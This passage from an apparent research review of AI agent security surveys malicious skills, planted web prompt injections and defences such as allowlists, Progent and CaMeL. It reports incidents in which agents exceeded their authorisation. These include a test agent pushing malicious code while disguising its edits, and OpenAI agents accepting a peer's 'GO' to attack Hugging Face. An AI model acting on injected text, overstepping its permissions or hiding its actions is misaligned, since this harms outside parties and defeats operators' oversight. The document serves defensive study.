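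The scanners read the file correctly. As Hoppe points out, a legitimate skill for new software would also send the agent to the latest documentation, and the only problem was who owned the address. A scanner that rejected every skill with such a link would reject many legitimate ones. According to SiliconANGLE, AIR has counted more than 17,800 public skills and other add-ons with the same weakness of taking instructions from unverified outside sources. Together they have 6.7 million installations, though most of the add-ons may never be attacked.

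Criminals used a similar delay a few weeks later against users of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, according to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. On July 2, the attackers copied Paperclip's entire source code into an account with a similar name. By July 5, the copied skills were listed on a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel, and they were still identical to the real ones. On July 11, the attackers added setup instructions that led agents to run a program that stole passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. By then the skills had a record of installations, and that day they reached eighth place on the registry's list of trending skills.

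The skills' main files still described ordinary tasks, so a reviewer who read only those files would have missed the hostile instructions. These were in a separate setup guide, which the agent was told to open only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. The check that Holzbauer and colleagues propose might also have failed, because the attacker had copied the whole project and the skills matched the code around them.

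The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI. Security researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed up for about three weeks after they became malicious. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. This suggests that checks on skills were less developed than checks on packages, though one campaign can't establish how well the two registries compare in general.

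Zenity's figure of 1.7 million installations is the total for the whole family of skills, and the firm does not know how many people were affected. Several of the skills each showed nearly 300,000 installations, so if people usually installed the family together, the number of separate installations may be closer to 300,000 than 1.7 million. One user or automated system could also account for many of them. An installation did not necessarily lead to theft, because an agent that never opened the setup guide might never have run the malware. However, Zenity recorded the malware collecting credentials in its own test runs.

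TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour, and hundreds of reserved but empty package names. Taking down a malicious skill's listing did not delete installed copies, so users had to remove those themselves.

In both cases, content changed between review and use, so an agent could act on material the reviewer had never seen. Pinning the skill to its reviewed version would have kept out the changed files in the Zenity case, but not the changed page in AIR's experiment, because the skill itself had stayed the same.

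A skill can also become unsafe when someone else takes over an address it depends on. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that depended on seven abandoned GitHub repositories whose names an outsider could have claimed, and they reserved the associated account names to prevent this. The most popular of these skills on one marketplace had 2,032 downloads. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, AIR later registered dead links that 925 live skills relied on, which AIR says gave it control of about 134,000 agents.

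MCP servers, too, often change after publication. Kraishan found that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifier. The registry entries of 370 servers (4.2%) moved to a different host, and software that had already installed the server got no notice. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish them from takeovers. Half of the servers that changed did so within a day of publication. The registry doesn't record the tools' definitions, so a server can change what its tools do without leaving a trace there.

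### Instructions planted on web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Many matches came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted them, partly in groups, and compared their judgements on samples. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 1 page in 124,000.

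Those pages belonged to only 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites). The sites' own operators wrote 80.6% of the injections as messages to visiting AI systems, while less than 2% came from user comments and posts.

To learn what the injections were for, Khodayari and colleagues added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. An injection can have several aims, so the shares for the different aims add up to more than 100%.

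| Apparent aim | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI's work | 8,894 | 57.8% |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 26.6% |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 20.1% |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17.1% |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 9.9% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

Marketing tricks therefore made up at most about a tenth of the injections. Pranks have no separate category. Nearly all the disruptive injections asked for useless output, such as random numbers, which could be a joke or an attempt to spoil data for companies that copy websites. Another 157 contained destructive commands, such as deleting a database. These and the 13 attempts at theft made up about 1% of the injections. They appeared on at most 151 pages, so fewer than 1 in 7 million addresses in the crawl carried one that the researchers could recognise.

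Because this result relies on a phrase list, it would not include an attacker who avoids familiar wording or simply makes a false claim. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and pages behind a login. Attackers choose where to publish, so an average for the whole web is a poor estimate of the risk in any one search.

Many of the injections would also have failed. The researchers tested them by asking 13 models to summarise pages in 5,200 trials. Some smaller models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its original structure. The tests measured whether a summary went wrong, so they don't show what an agent with an email account or a payment card would have done.

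Google searched Common Crawl for prompt injections, using pattern matching, then its Gemini model, then human reviewers. It found pranks, advice on how to summarise a page, marketing, attempts to keep AI away, and a few attempts to steal or destroy data. The malicious injections seemed unsophisticated, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google reports that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no starting number, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands.

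Newer counts of narrower parts of the web also suggest that most messages to AI are not attacks. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined the headers (technical notes that a server sends with a page) of 217 million web responses. Andrews found 7,959 sites whose headers addressed AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. Andrews's company, Signals Corps, also read files that 113,457 sites provide specifically for AI systems, and found two injection attempts.

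Security companies find more worrying cases because they look for malicious sites. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes a scam page, first reported in December 2025, with hidden text meant to get an AI reviewer to approve its advertisement. Other pages had text meant to trigger unauthorised payments or the destruction of data. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such text fooled a deployed advertisement checker. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These cases show that people are attempting serious attacks, but not how often an ordinary agent would encounter one.

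### From listings to actual use

An agent that picked 100 skills at random from a marketplace where 0.16% were malicious would have about a 15% chance of picking at least one malicious one (1 − 0.9984¹⁰⁰). But agents don't pick at random, and a well-written description can lead them to choose a disguised copy. An agent that installs only a few well-known skills may have a much lower risk, unless attackers have copied those skills.

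A share of listings gives a skill that nobody uses the same weight as one with 100,000 users. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) surveyed 6,309 skill listings from July and August 2026 on two marketplaces, deliberately leaving out the most popular skills and the unused ones. Its sample therefore covers only skills of middling popularity and can't give a rate for either marketplace as a whole. One publisher contributed 266 of the listings, while half of the publishers contributed only one each, so a single publisher's habits can also influence the result.

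A tool's popularity is a poor guide to its safety. In Kraishan's census, the scanner flagged serious weaknesses in 7.5% of the most popular tenth of MCP servers, compared with 11.1% of all servers, but the rate did not fall steadily as popularity rose. A malicious tool's popularity may also be part of the attack, as it was when the copied Paperclip skills reached the trending list.

None of the installation counts show whether an agent or a person chose the tool. AIR advertised its skill on Instagram, so people probably made many of the decisions to install it. An agent that searches a marketplace by itself might install more or fewer malicious skills than these users did.

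Many of the figures also come from companies that profit from concern about these risks. AIR released a scanner on the day it published its findings about dead links, and Sequoia Capital, which describes both, has invested in AIR. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that Zenity sells security for agents and used the case to promote a free scanning tool. Tech Edition's *ESET commits €40 million to AI security* reports ESET's counts alongside the company's new investment in AI security products.

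Companies that sell scanning have a reason to lead with their largest number, which is usually a count of suspicious items or total installations. Their findings can still be accurate. ESET's rate for malicious skills, about 0.3%, is close to the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues confirmed by running the skills, and Zenity's report led two large companies to remove malware. Confirmed malicious behaviour is better evidence of an attack than these larger counts, but it doesn't show how many users were harmed.

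## Incidents in deployed and tested systems

Unlike the surveys, incident reports can show what an agent did with hostile material and whether anyone came to harm. The most useful reports make clear what access the agent gained, who could influence it through that access, what happened as a result, and what limited the harm.

### An instruction file in the wrong folder

Coding agents look for their instruction files in the folder where they start work. Codex and several other agents use a file called AGENTS.md. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that since September, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md in folders that lack Claude's own instruction file.

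In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a case on a customer's computer. A coding agent started in the Downloads folder, which contained a hostile AGENTS.md. The harness loaded the file automatically, as its developer intended, and the agent treated this stranger's text as its working instructions. It then tried to install a package already known to be malicious. The agent itself chose to add only the package, since the harness had loaded the file.

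An AGENTS.md file in a project usually comes from the people who work on the project, but a Downloads folder holds whatever the browser has saved. Forever Security says that just visiting a website can put such a file there. But David (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the company could not determine how the file in this case had arrived, so the case doesn't confirm that a website was the source.

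Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran. The company sells monitoring for AI agents, and KIberblick calls the company's report partly an advertisement. In Forever Security's own tests, similar files also took control of Codex and Claude Code, which suggests that the problem affects more than one product.

Deployed agents have also installed code that nobody has vetted. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes researchers whose test code recorded which programs had installed it. Those programs included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

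### A second agent that users had not chosen

Cline is an open-source coding agent. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that in December 2025 the project's maintainers set up Claude to sort incoming reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run commands while analysing it. The maintainers, rather than Claude itself, had decided to give it this access. But the arrangement let any GitHub user try to use Claude's authority, as Hardy's customer had used the compiler's.

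Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on January 1, 2026. Cline did not act until Khan made it public on February 9, and then removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes. The maintainers also tried to cancel the exposed credentials, but they deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active.

On February 17, someone used that credential to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program. The program was unchanged, but installing it also installed another agent, OpenClaw. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes a security blog, grith.ai, which says the attacker obtained the credential through instructions in the title of a GitHub report. The 4,000 in the headline is an estimate of downloads, not affected machines.

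Cline rates the impact as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and nobody took any user data. The blog that LWN quotes calls OpenClaw a separate agent with full access to the user's system. Both descriptions can be true. The users received a powerful agent they had not chosen, about two weeks after hundreds of malicious skills had appeared in its marketplace.

Cline replaced the altered version after about eight hours, and its code editor extensions were unaffected, as The Hacker News (2026) also reports. But the harm stayed low mainly because of what the attacker chose to install. The attacker could have used the same credential to send malware to the same users.

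### Attackers that look for AI systems

In the Cline case, a person appears to have attacked an AI agent, but attackers can also automate the search for targets. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, reports on a malicious AI agent that searches for exposed language models to hijack. It recruits other agents for a cryptomining operation, which uses computing power to earn cryptocurrency. In this case, the attacker's agent expands its own access, and the systems at risk are those that operators have left open to the internet.

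An attack on such a system can destroy data as well as use up computing power. Slashdot's *AI Agent Executes 'First' End-To-End Ransomware Attack* relays a report by the security company Sysdig about an AI agent that got in through an exposed copy of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The agent stole credentials, compromised a production database and destroyed data.

QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* describes a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) that the company observed in July 2026. The botnet automatically scans cloud providers' address ranges, targets AI services and MCP servers, and collects credentials.

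These reports add urgency to Kraishan's finding that some MCP servers accept connections without proper authentication. An agent that sets up such a server to finish a task would give the scanners another target. The reports are evidence that attackers look for AI services, but not that agents commonly expose them, because people may have set up all the exposed systems in these three cases.

### Agents that acted against outsiders in a UK test

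In the hacking exercise with internet access, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but this is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs also influenced each other. One agent posted public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left there. Later agents found and used them.

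The agents had added a channel that AISI did not plan. The messages were public, so an outsider could have left a misleading reply for the next agent to find. AISI describes only agents using the channel, but the agents evidently trusted messages whose source they could not easily confirm.

Most of the attempted influence came from the agents and was aimed at outsiders. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people files, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run them. The agent acted as both a malicious content provider and a supply-chain attacker.

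AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of a security alert. It says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, because the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI is unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

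### Strangers on an unapproved channel at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. The agents were supposed to work separately, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used an unapproved message board that some of the agents had created. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there within a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

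The board exposed each agent to influence from hundreds of others. Nearly all of them ran on one of two OpenAI models, but they had different tasks. Agents gave orders to other agents even though no user had given them authority over each other. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

Some agents treated these messages as permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but recognised that its instructions covered only the test target. It paused until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then carried on as if it had authorisation. Unlike Hardy's compiler, this agent had identified the limits of its authority before it exceeded them.

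Other agents refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical." Another objected when an agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner, and the agent that asked dropped the idea. The board could therefore also lead agents to hold back. But refusals were rare. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found a handful of agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried.

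Agents also joined for reasons other than peer pressure. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. It classified 97 as wanting information about how the benchmark would score them, 25 as having received an assignment, and 21 as wanting to help the others. Most agents therefore seem to have joined more for what the board offered them than because they were told to.

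An accurate source with no hostile content also misled the agents. They had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scoring would check how they had found an answer, but OpenAI's version had no such check. Many already had the correct answer and kept working on the attack to satisfy the check they expected.

Agents on the board also had trouble telling who had written a message. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys. A signature can show that a particular agent wrote "GO", but not that the agent was authorized to give permission. One agent appeared to trust a signature without checking it.

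The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. By then the attack had slowed, because many agents, including its main coordinators, had stopped running at about the same time on July 12. Wijk and colleagues do not know why they stopped, so luck may have partly limited the harm.

OpenAI had not applied the safeguards that protect its public products. In a test it created after the incident, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it used the harness and system prompt of ChatGPT, OpenAI's public assistant. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often the public product would behave this way. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. They found errors in its work and warn that it may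 have described the agents too charitably.

Later reports suggest that the behaviour also occurred outside OpenAI's internal systems. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Fortune (2026) reports that volunteers then found agents on more public sites, and that agents were searching the web for exposed credentials and reusing them. Exchanging information on a public site is riskier than on an internal one, because an attacker could post there too.

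### Security failure or rogue AI

Experts disagree about what the OpenAI case shows. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" about agents that work around controls and take dangerous actions no human directed. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three independent investigators, takes a similar view in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. The analyst firm Forrester calls the case a "security facepalm". Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress, quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, says the main trigger was that researchers had assigned about 200 impossible tasks.

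Bernstein's figure needs a small correction. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, but some of those may have been solvable. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so he is probably right that unsolvable work contributed a great deal.

There is good evidence of an ordinary security failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI itself says an internal team had noticed agents using a message board in late May.

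Weak barriers explain how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why they tried. Most software reports an error and stops when a connection is blocked. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

"Rogue" can also mislead, because it suggests that the agents had their own aims. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* says instead that the agent pursued its objective far beyond what the researchers intended. That description fits most of the evidence from both tests, in which agents were trying to complete their assigned work. It fits less well for the OpenAI agents that stopped their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group.

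The two readings can both be true, and they call for different fixes. Stronger isolation could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not make an agent question a "GO" from a stranger, and many deployed agents need outside messages to do their jobs.

A third reading, that the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools, is harder to defend. Some commentators suspected this, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but a government body reported the British case, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems five days before OpenAI admitted its part in it.

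### From cases to rates

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. The Cline incident showed that agents with access to strangers' text are a danger outside laboratories too, and the OpenAI incident showed that an agent can accept permission from another agent that has no authority to give it.

Like the earlier case studies, these incidents don't show how common such incidents are. Forever Security described one customer's machine, but the number of agents that start work in a Downloads folder is unknown. In the OpenAI case, 1,200 agents out of tens of thousands used the board, but the rest didn't necessarily refuse, since many may never have found it. AISI's 122 runs weren't a sample of ordinary use either.

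Published cases are also a biased selection. Companies can report only what they detect, and security vendors have more reason to publish dramatic cases than dull ones. The record omits quiet failures, which makes the risk look smaller, and the many sessions in which an agent ignored hostile text, which makes it look larger. The net effect is unknown.

More cases have come to light since July. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later made similar admissions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically. To calculate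 incident rates from those records, the companies would also have to publish how many agents they ran and under what conditions.

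## Tests of limits on what an agent may add and reach

An operator can restrict which sources and tools an agent adds, or what the agent can do once it has them. Nearly all published tests measure the second kind of restriction. Hardly any studies have compared agents with and without approved lists, signatures or trial runs, so the evidence on those controls comes mostly from the surveys and incidents above.

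### Approved lists and vetted directories

An approved list names the sources and tools that an agent may use. A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks requests for any tool that isn't listed. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends recording each tool's owner, its expected effects and the agents that may use it. A vetted directory is a larger list that somebody else maintains. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers route outside tools through such directories but let users add their own tools.

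The Forum describes a similar check for web addresses, which stops an agent from automatically opening an address that isn't already in a public index. An address an attacker made up to carry stolen data would normally fail this check.

An allowlist keeps out everything its maintainers have not seen, including packages registered under invented names, but it can still admit malicious items that review misses. Participants in Dai and colleagues' test could not tell disguised tool descriptions from genuine ones, and AIR's skill passed every scanner that AIR tried.

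How much limits reduce an agent's usefulness depends on the task. In the skill-search tests by Liu, Ji and colleagues, agents did much better with skills that people had selected for each task than with public skills the agents found themselves, so a good list of approved skills can be more useful than open access. But a list reduces usefulness most on tasks its maintainers did not foresee.

A model can also pick the tools a task needs before the agent starts and remove the rest. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of filter in *Progent*. It blocked more useful work than their own system and let more attacks through. Allowing or removing whole tools is too coarse, since an agent allowed to send email can send it to anyone.

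### Signatures, pinned versions and trial runs

To sign a tool, its publisher computes a fingerprint of the files, which changes if anyone alters them, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The harness recomputes the fingerprint, checks it against the signature using the publisher's public key, and refuses the tool if they don't match. To pin a tool, the operator records the exact version that someone reviewed, and the harness installs only that version.

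A signature shows who published a tool and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the publisher is honest. The attackers who copied Paperclip could have signed their own copies. Signatures also help only when verification is turned on, and Deng and colleagues found that OpenClaw loads plugins without strict integrity checks and lets users turn off signature verification and sandboxing.

Pinning covers only the files the operator installs. If an MCP server runs on someone else's machine, the operator can pin its description but not its code. OpenAI's guide recommends keeping any new function switched off until someone reviews it, because an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write. Pinning also keeps out security fixes, so someone has to review those too.

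An operator can first run an unvetted tool in a sandbox with sample data and fake passwords, and record what it tries to contact. Liu, Chen and colleagues found malicious skills this way, but their short test did not set off many of the triggers. A trial also covers only the version that ran. The copied Paperclip skills were harmless for their first few days on the registry, so they would have passed a trial then and stolen passwords a week later. Trials work better with pinning, which ensures that the version that passed is the one later given real data.

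### Permissions that follow the task

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege to the choice of tool, whether the current step needs it, which recipient or file the agent names, how much data comes back, and how much authority a subagent receives. OpenAI's guide gives the example of an agent that pays invoices and notices that a subscription is about to lapse. Renewing the contract is not part of the agent's task, even if the vendor and the amount are both within its limits.

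Ordinary credentials are rarely this precise. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one GitHub project. The task needs two read-only tools, but a common type of GitHub token gives the assistant about 40, including 16 that can make changes, in every project the user can access. Agents also don't reliably choose tools with less privilege. The paper cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases.

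Progent works out the permissions from the user's request:

1. Before the agent reads any outside material, a model writes a policy for the task. A rule might allow the agent to search emails, but only those from one sender.
2. A program compares each tool call with the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. After a tool returns new information, a model may propose a new policy.
4. A solver, a program for logical problems, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent adopts P′ automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Any other change needs approval.

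Suppose a user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's latest email says. Alice's email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, but one of those emails tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Both requests require a wider policy, and both come from emails. The solver can't tell which one the user would want, so it can only make sure that neither takes effect unnoticed.

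With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On Agent Security Bench, another set of injection tests, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

The 1.0% comes from a setting that approved every request to widen the policy, so the guarantee against unapproved widening had no effect and the protection came from the policies the model wrote. With a fixed initial policy, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every widening, but that result assumes a careful reviewer. Most of the failures on Agent Security Bench involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled genuine ones, and Shi and colleagues doubt that people could have spotted them.

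Progent also restricts an agent's actions more than its inputs. In the AgentDojo tests, the agent could always use non-sensitive, read-only tools. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that attacks on the agent's written answer remain possible because Progent checks only tool calls.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) bases its policy on the scopes that services such as Gmail already use to group their functions, instead of relying on a model to write the policy. A scope is a set of permissions that a user can grant to an outside program. The agent starts with none and submits the calls it plans to make. MiniScope calculates the least sensitive scopes that cover those calls, asks the user to grant them, and blocks any call outside them. It also keeps the user's credentials away from the agent.

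In tests on synthetic requests for ten real applications, MiniScope added at most 7% to the running time. Proprietary models asked to choose the smallest set of permissions found it only 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the user had to confirm between 18% and 60% of the time, depending on the kind of user. The evaluation measured permissions, delay and user effort but not attack success rate, so MiniScope can't be compared with Progent on that measure. MiniScope also can't stop an agent from misusing a permission the user has granted. For example, a hijacked agent that is allowed to send email can send the wrong email.

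A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. An agent might be able to read a report with access to either one folder or all PDF files, and neither permission contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope picks one set by assigning costs and does not address whether another would be equally good.

Newer systems limit an agent's permissions in different ways. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which sets the maximum permissions for a whole task before a coding agent reads any text in the project. Subagents can receive only part of those permissions. AgenTRIM filters the available tools at each step, and PAuth derives permissions from parts of the user's request. *Authorization Architectures* warns that requests can be ambiguous and that researchers have not agreed how to evaluate such systems. It recommends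 measuring wrongly refused actions, delay and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) moves toward this by measuring useful work both with simulated human approval and with every action that needs approval refused.

### Temporary permissions and separate identities

Checking every call doesn't remove permissions that the agent no longer needs. *CreepScope* (2026) treats whether calls are authorised and whether unneeded permissions are removed as separate properties. An agent can make only authorised calls and still hold a password it no longer needs when it later reads a hostile page. Temporary permissions address this by expiring when the task ends or after a fixed time.

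Parkinson and colleagues propose lending permissions to the agent and deducting each loan from a budget. In their example, the agent can keep read access for up to 60 minutes and write access for up to 20, and the budget refills slowly. The deduction is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. If the combination has three parts, the multiplier is 1.5 when the session has one part and 3 when it has two, and the system refuses the third however much budget remains.

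Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated attack on an agent that is summarising public bug reports. A planted instruction makes the agent request access to one private project after another. It gets access to eight before the budget runs short, and the system refuses both of its attempts to publish. They chose the settings to show how the idea works, so the simulation isn't evidence that the idea would work in practice. The system also wouldn't prevent every harm, since an agent can leak a secret within seconds of getting access.

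Withdrawing access can also take longer than it seems. According to OpenAI's guide, stopping a task may leave its credentials valid, and cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way. The Frontier Model Forum says temporary permissions are inconvenient for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

These controls are easier to apply if the agent has its own account. In OpenAI's scheme, each task gets a token that identifies the agent, the user it works for and the purpose. The agent's software exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works on one service, which checks what the agent may do there. The operator can then see which actions the agent took and revoke its access without locking out the user. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and limited roles may reach sensitive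 data that nobody meant it to have.

Giving an agent an identity doesn't solve the confused deputy problem, because it establishes which agent made a request but not whose text prompted it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent has but don't even authorise each call by default.

Some browsing agents also offer a logged-out mode, in which they visit websites without the user's passwords or active logins. A hostile page can still mislead such an agent, but can't use it to act in the user's accounts. The agent also can't do anything that requires an account, such as checking an order. None of these documents measures how often separate identities or logged-out browsing prevents attacks.

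### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the lethal trifecta into a design rule and extends it from data theft to any change an agent can make. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A.** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B.** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C.** It can change state or communicate externally.

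An agent that needs all three and can't restart with an empty context should work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions. If an agent asks for a new tool halfway through a task, whether to grant the request depends on what the agent already has.

| The agent has | It asks for | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, because it reads incoming mail and the user's files | A calendar reader from an approved source | Allowed, because the reader adds no new property |
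| A and C, because it searches the web and fills in forms | Access to the company's files | Supervision, or C must be switched off first |
| B and C, because it changes code on internal systems | An unfamiliar package from a public registry | Supervision, because the package's text and output add A |

The last row matters most for agents that widen their own access. Almost any unfamiliar tool, even a simple calculator, adds A because a stranger wrote its description and controls its output.

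Meta allows an agent to change its combination of properties during a session. For example, an agent could search the web and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Parkinson and colleagues would not allow this, because in their design a session keeps every property it has ever had. Keeping A and B makes sense because hostile text and private data stay in the agent's context, but keeping C makes less sense because a channel the operator has really closed can't leak data the agent reads later.

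Meta reports no attack success rates for the rule. It warns that a user may blindly approve a request, and that the rule doesn't cover problems such as spam or the agent's own mistakes.

### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

CaMeL decides what an agent will do before the agent reads anything untrusted. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed it in 2025, building on Willison's earlier idea of dividing the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the parts:

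1. A privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the tools and stores their results without showing them to the privileged model.
3. When the plan needs a fact from a document, the interpreter gives the document to a quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns a value in a fixed format, such as an email address.
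4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it, and tracks which values depend on others. This is provenance tracking.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a security rule that looks at the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and tell him the meeting is at three. The program reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message. If an attacker posts an instruction in the channel to delete the user's calendar, it has no effect, because no line of the program deletes anything.

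A hostile post could also give a false address for Bob. The program would run as planned and send the message to the attacker. A security rule can prevent this by blocking messages to any address that came from the channel, but it would also block messages to Bob's real address if he had posted it there.

CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add new actions. This doesn't ensure that summaries are accurate or that security rules are correct. The guarantee also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. A poisoned description would go straight to the privileged model, so an agent that adds unfamiliar tools weakens the part CaMeL depends on most.

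### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL requires a model to write a correct program without seeing the data, and this hurts stronger models less. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave five models 112 professional tasks in which a main agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These tests used no security rules, so they measure only the effect of the fixed plan. Strict rules would probably block more useful work.

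In another test, with 949 attacked tasks per model, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the test gives no evidence of a benefit for that model. But these attacks were fixed, and Gray Swan's results show that a model can do badly against an attacker that learns. CaMeL may still be worth using with a strong model because its guarantee doesn't depend on how an attacker words the instruction.

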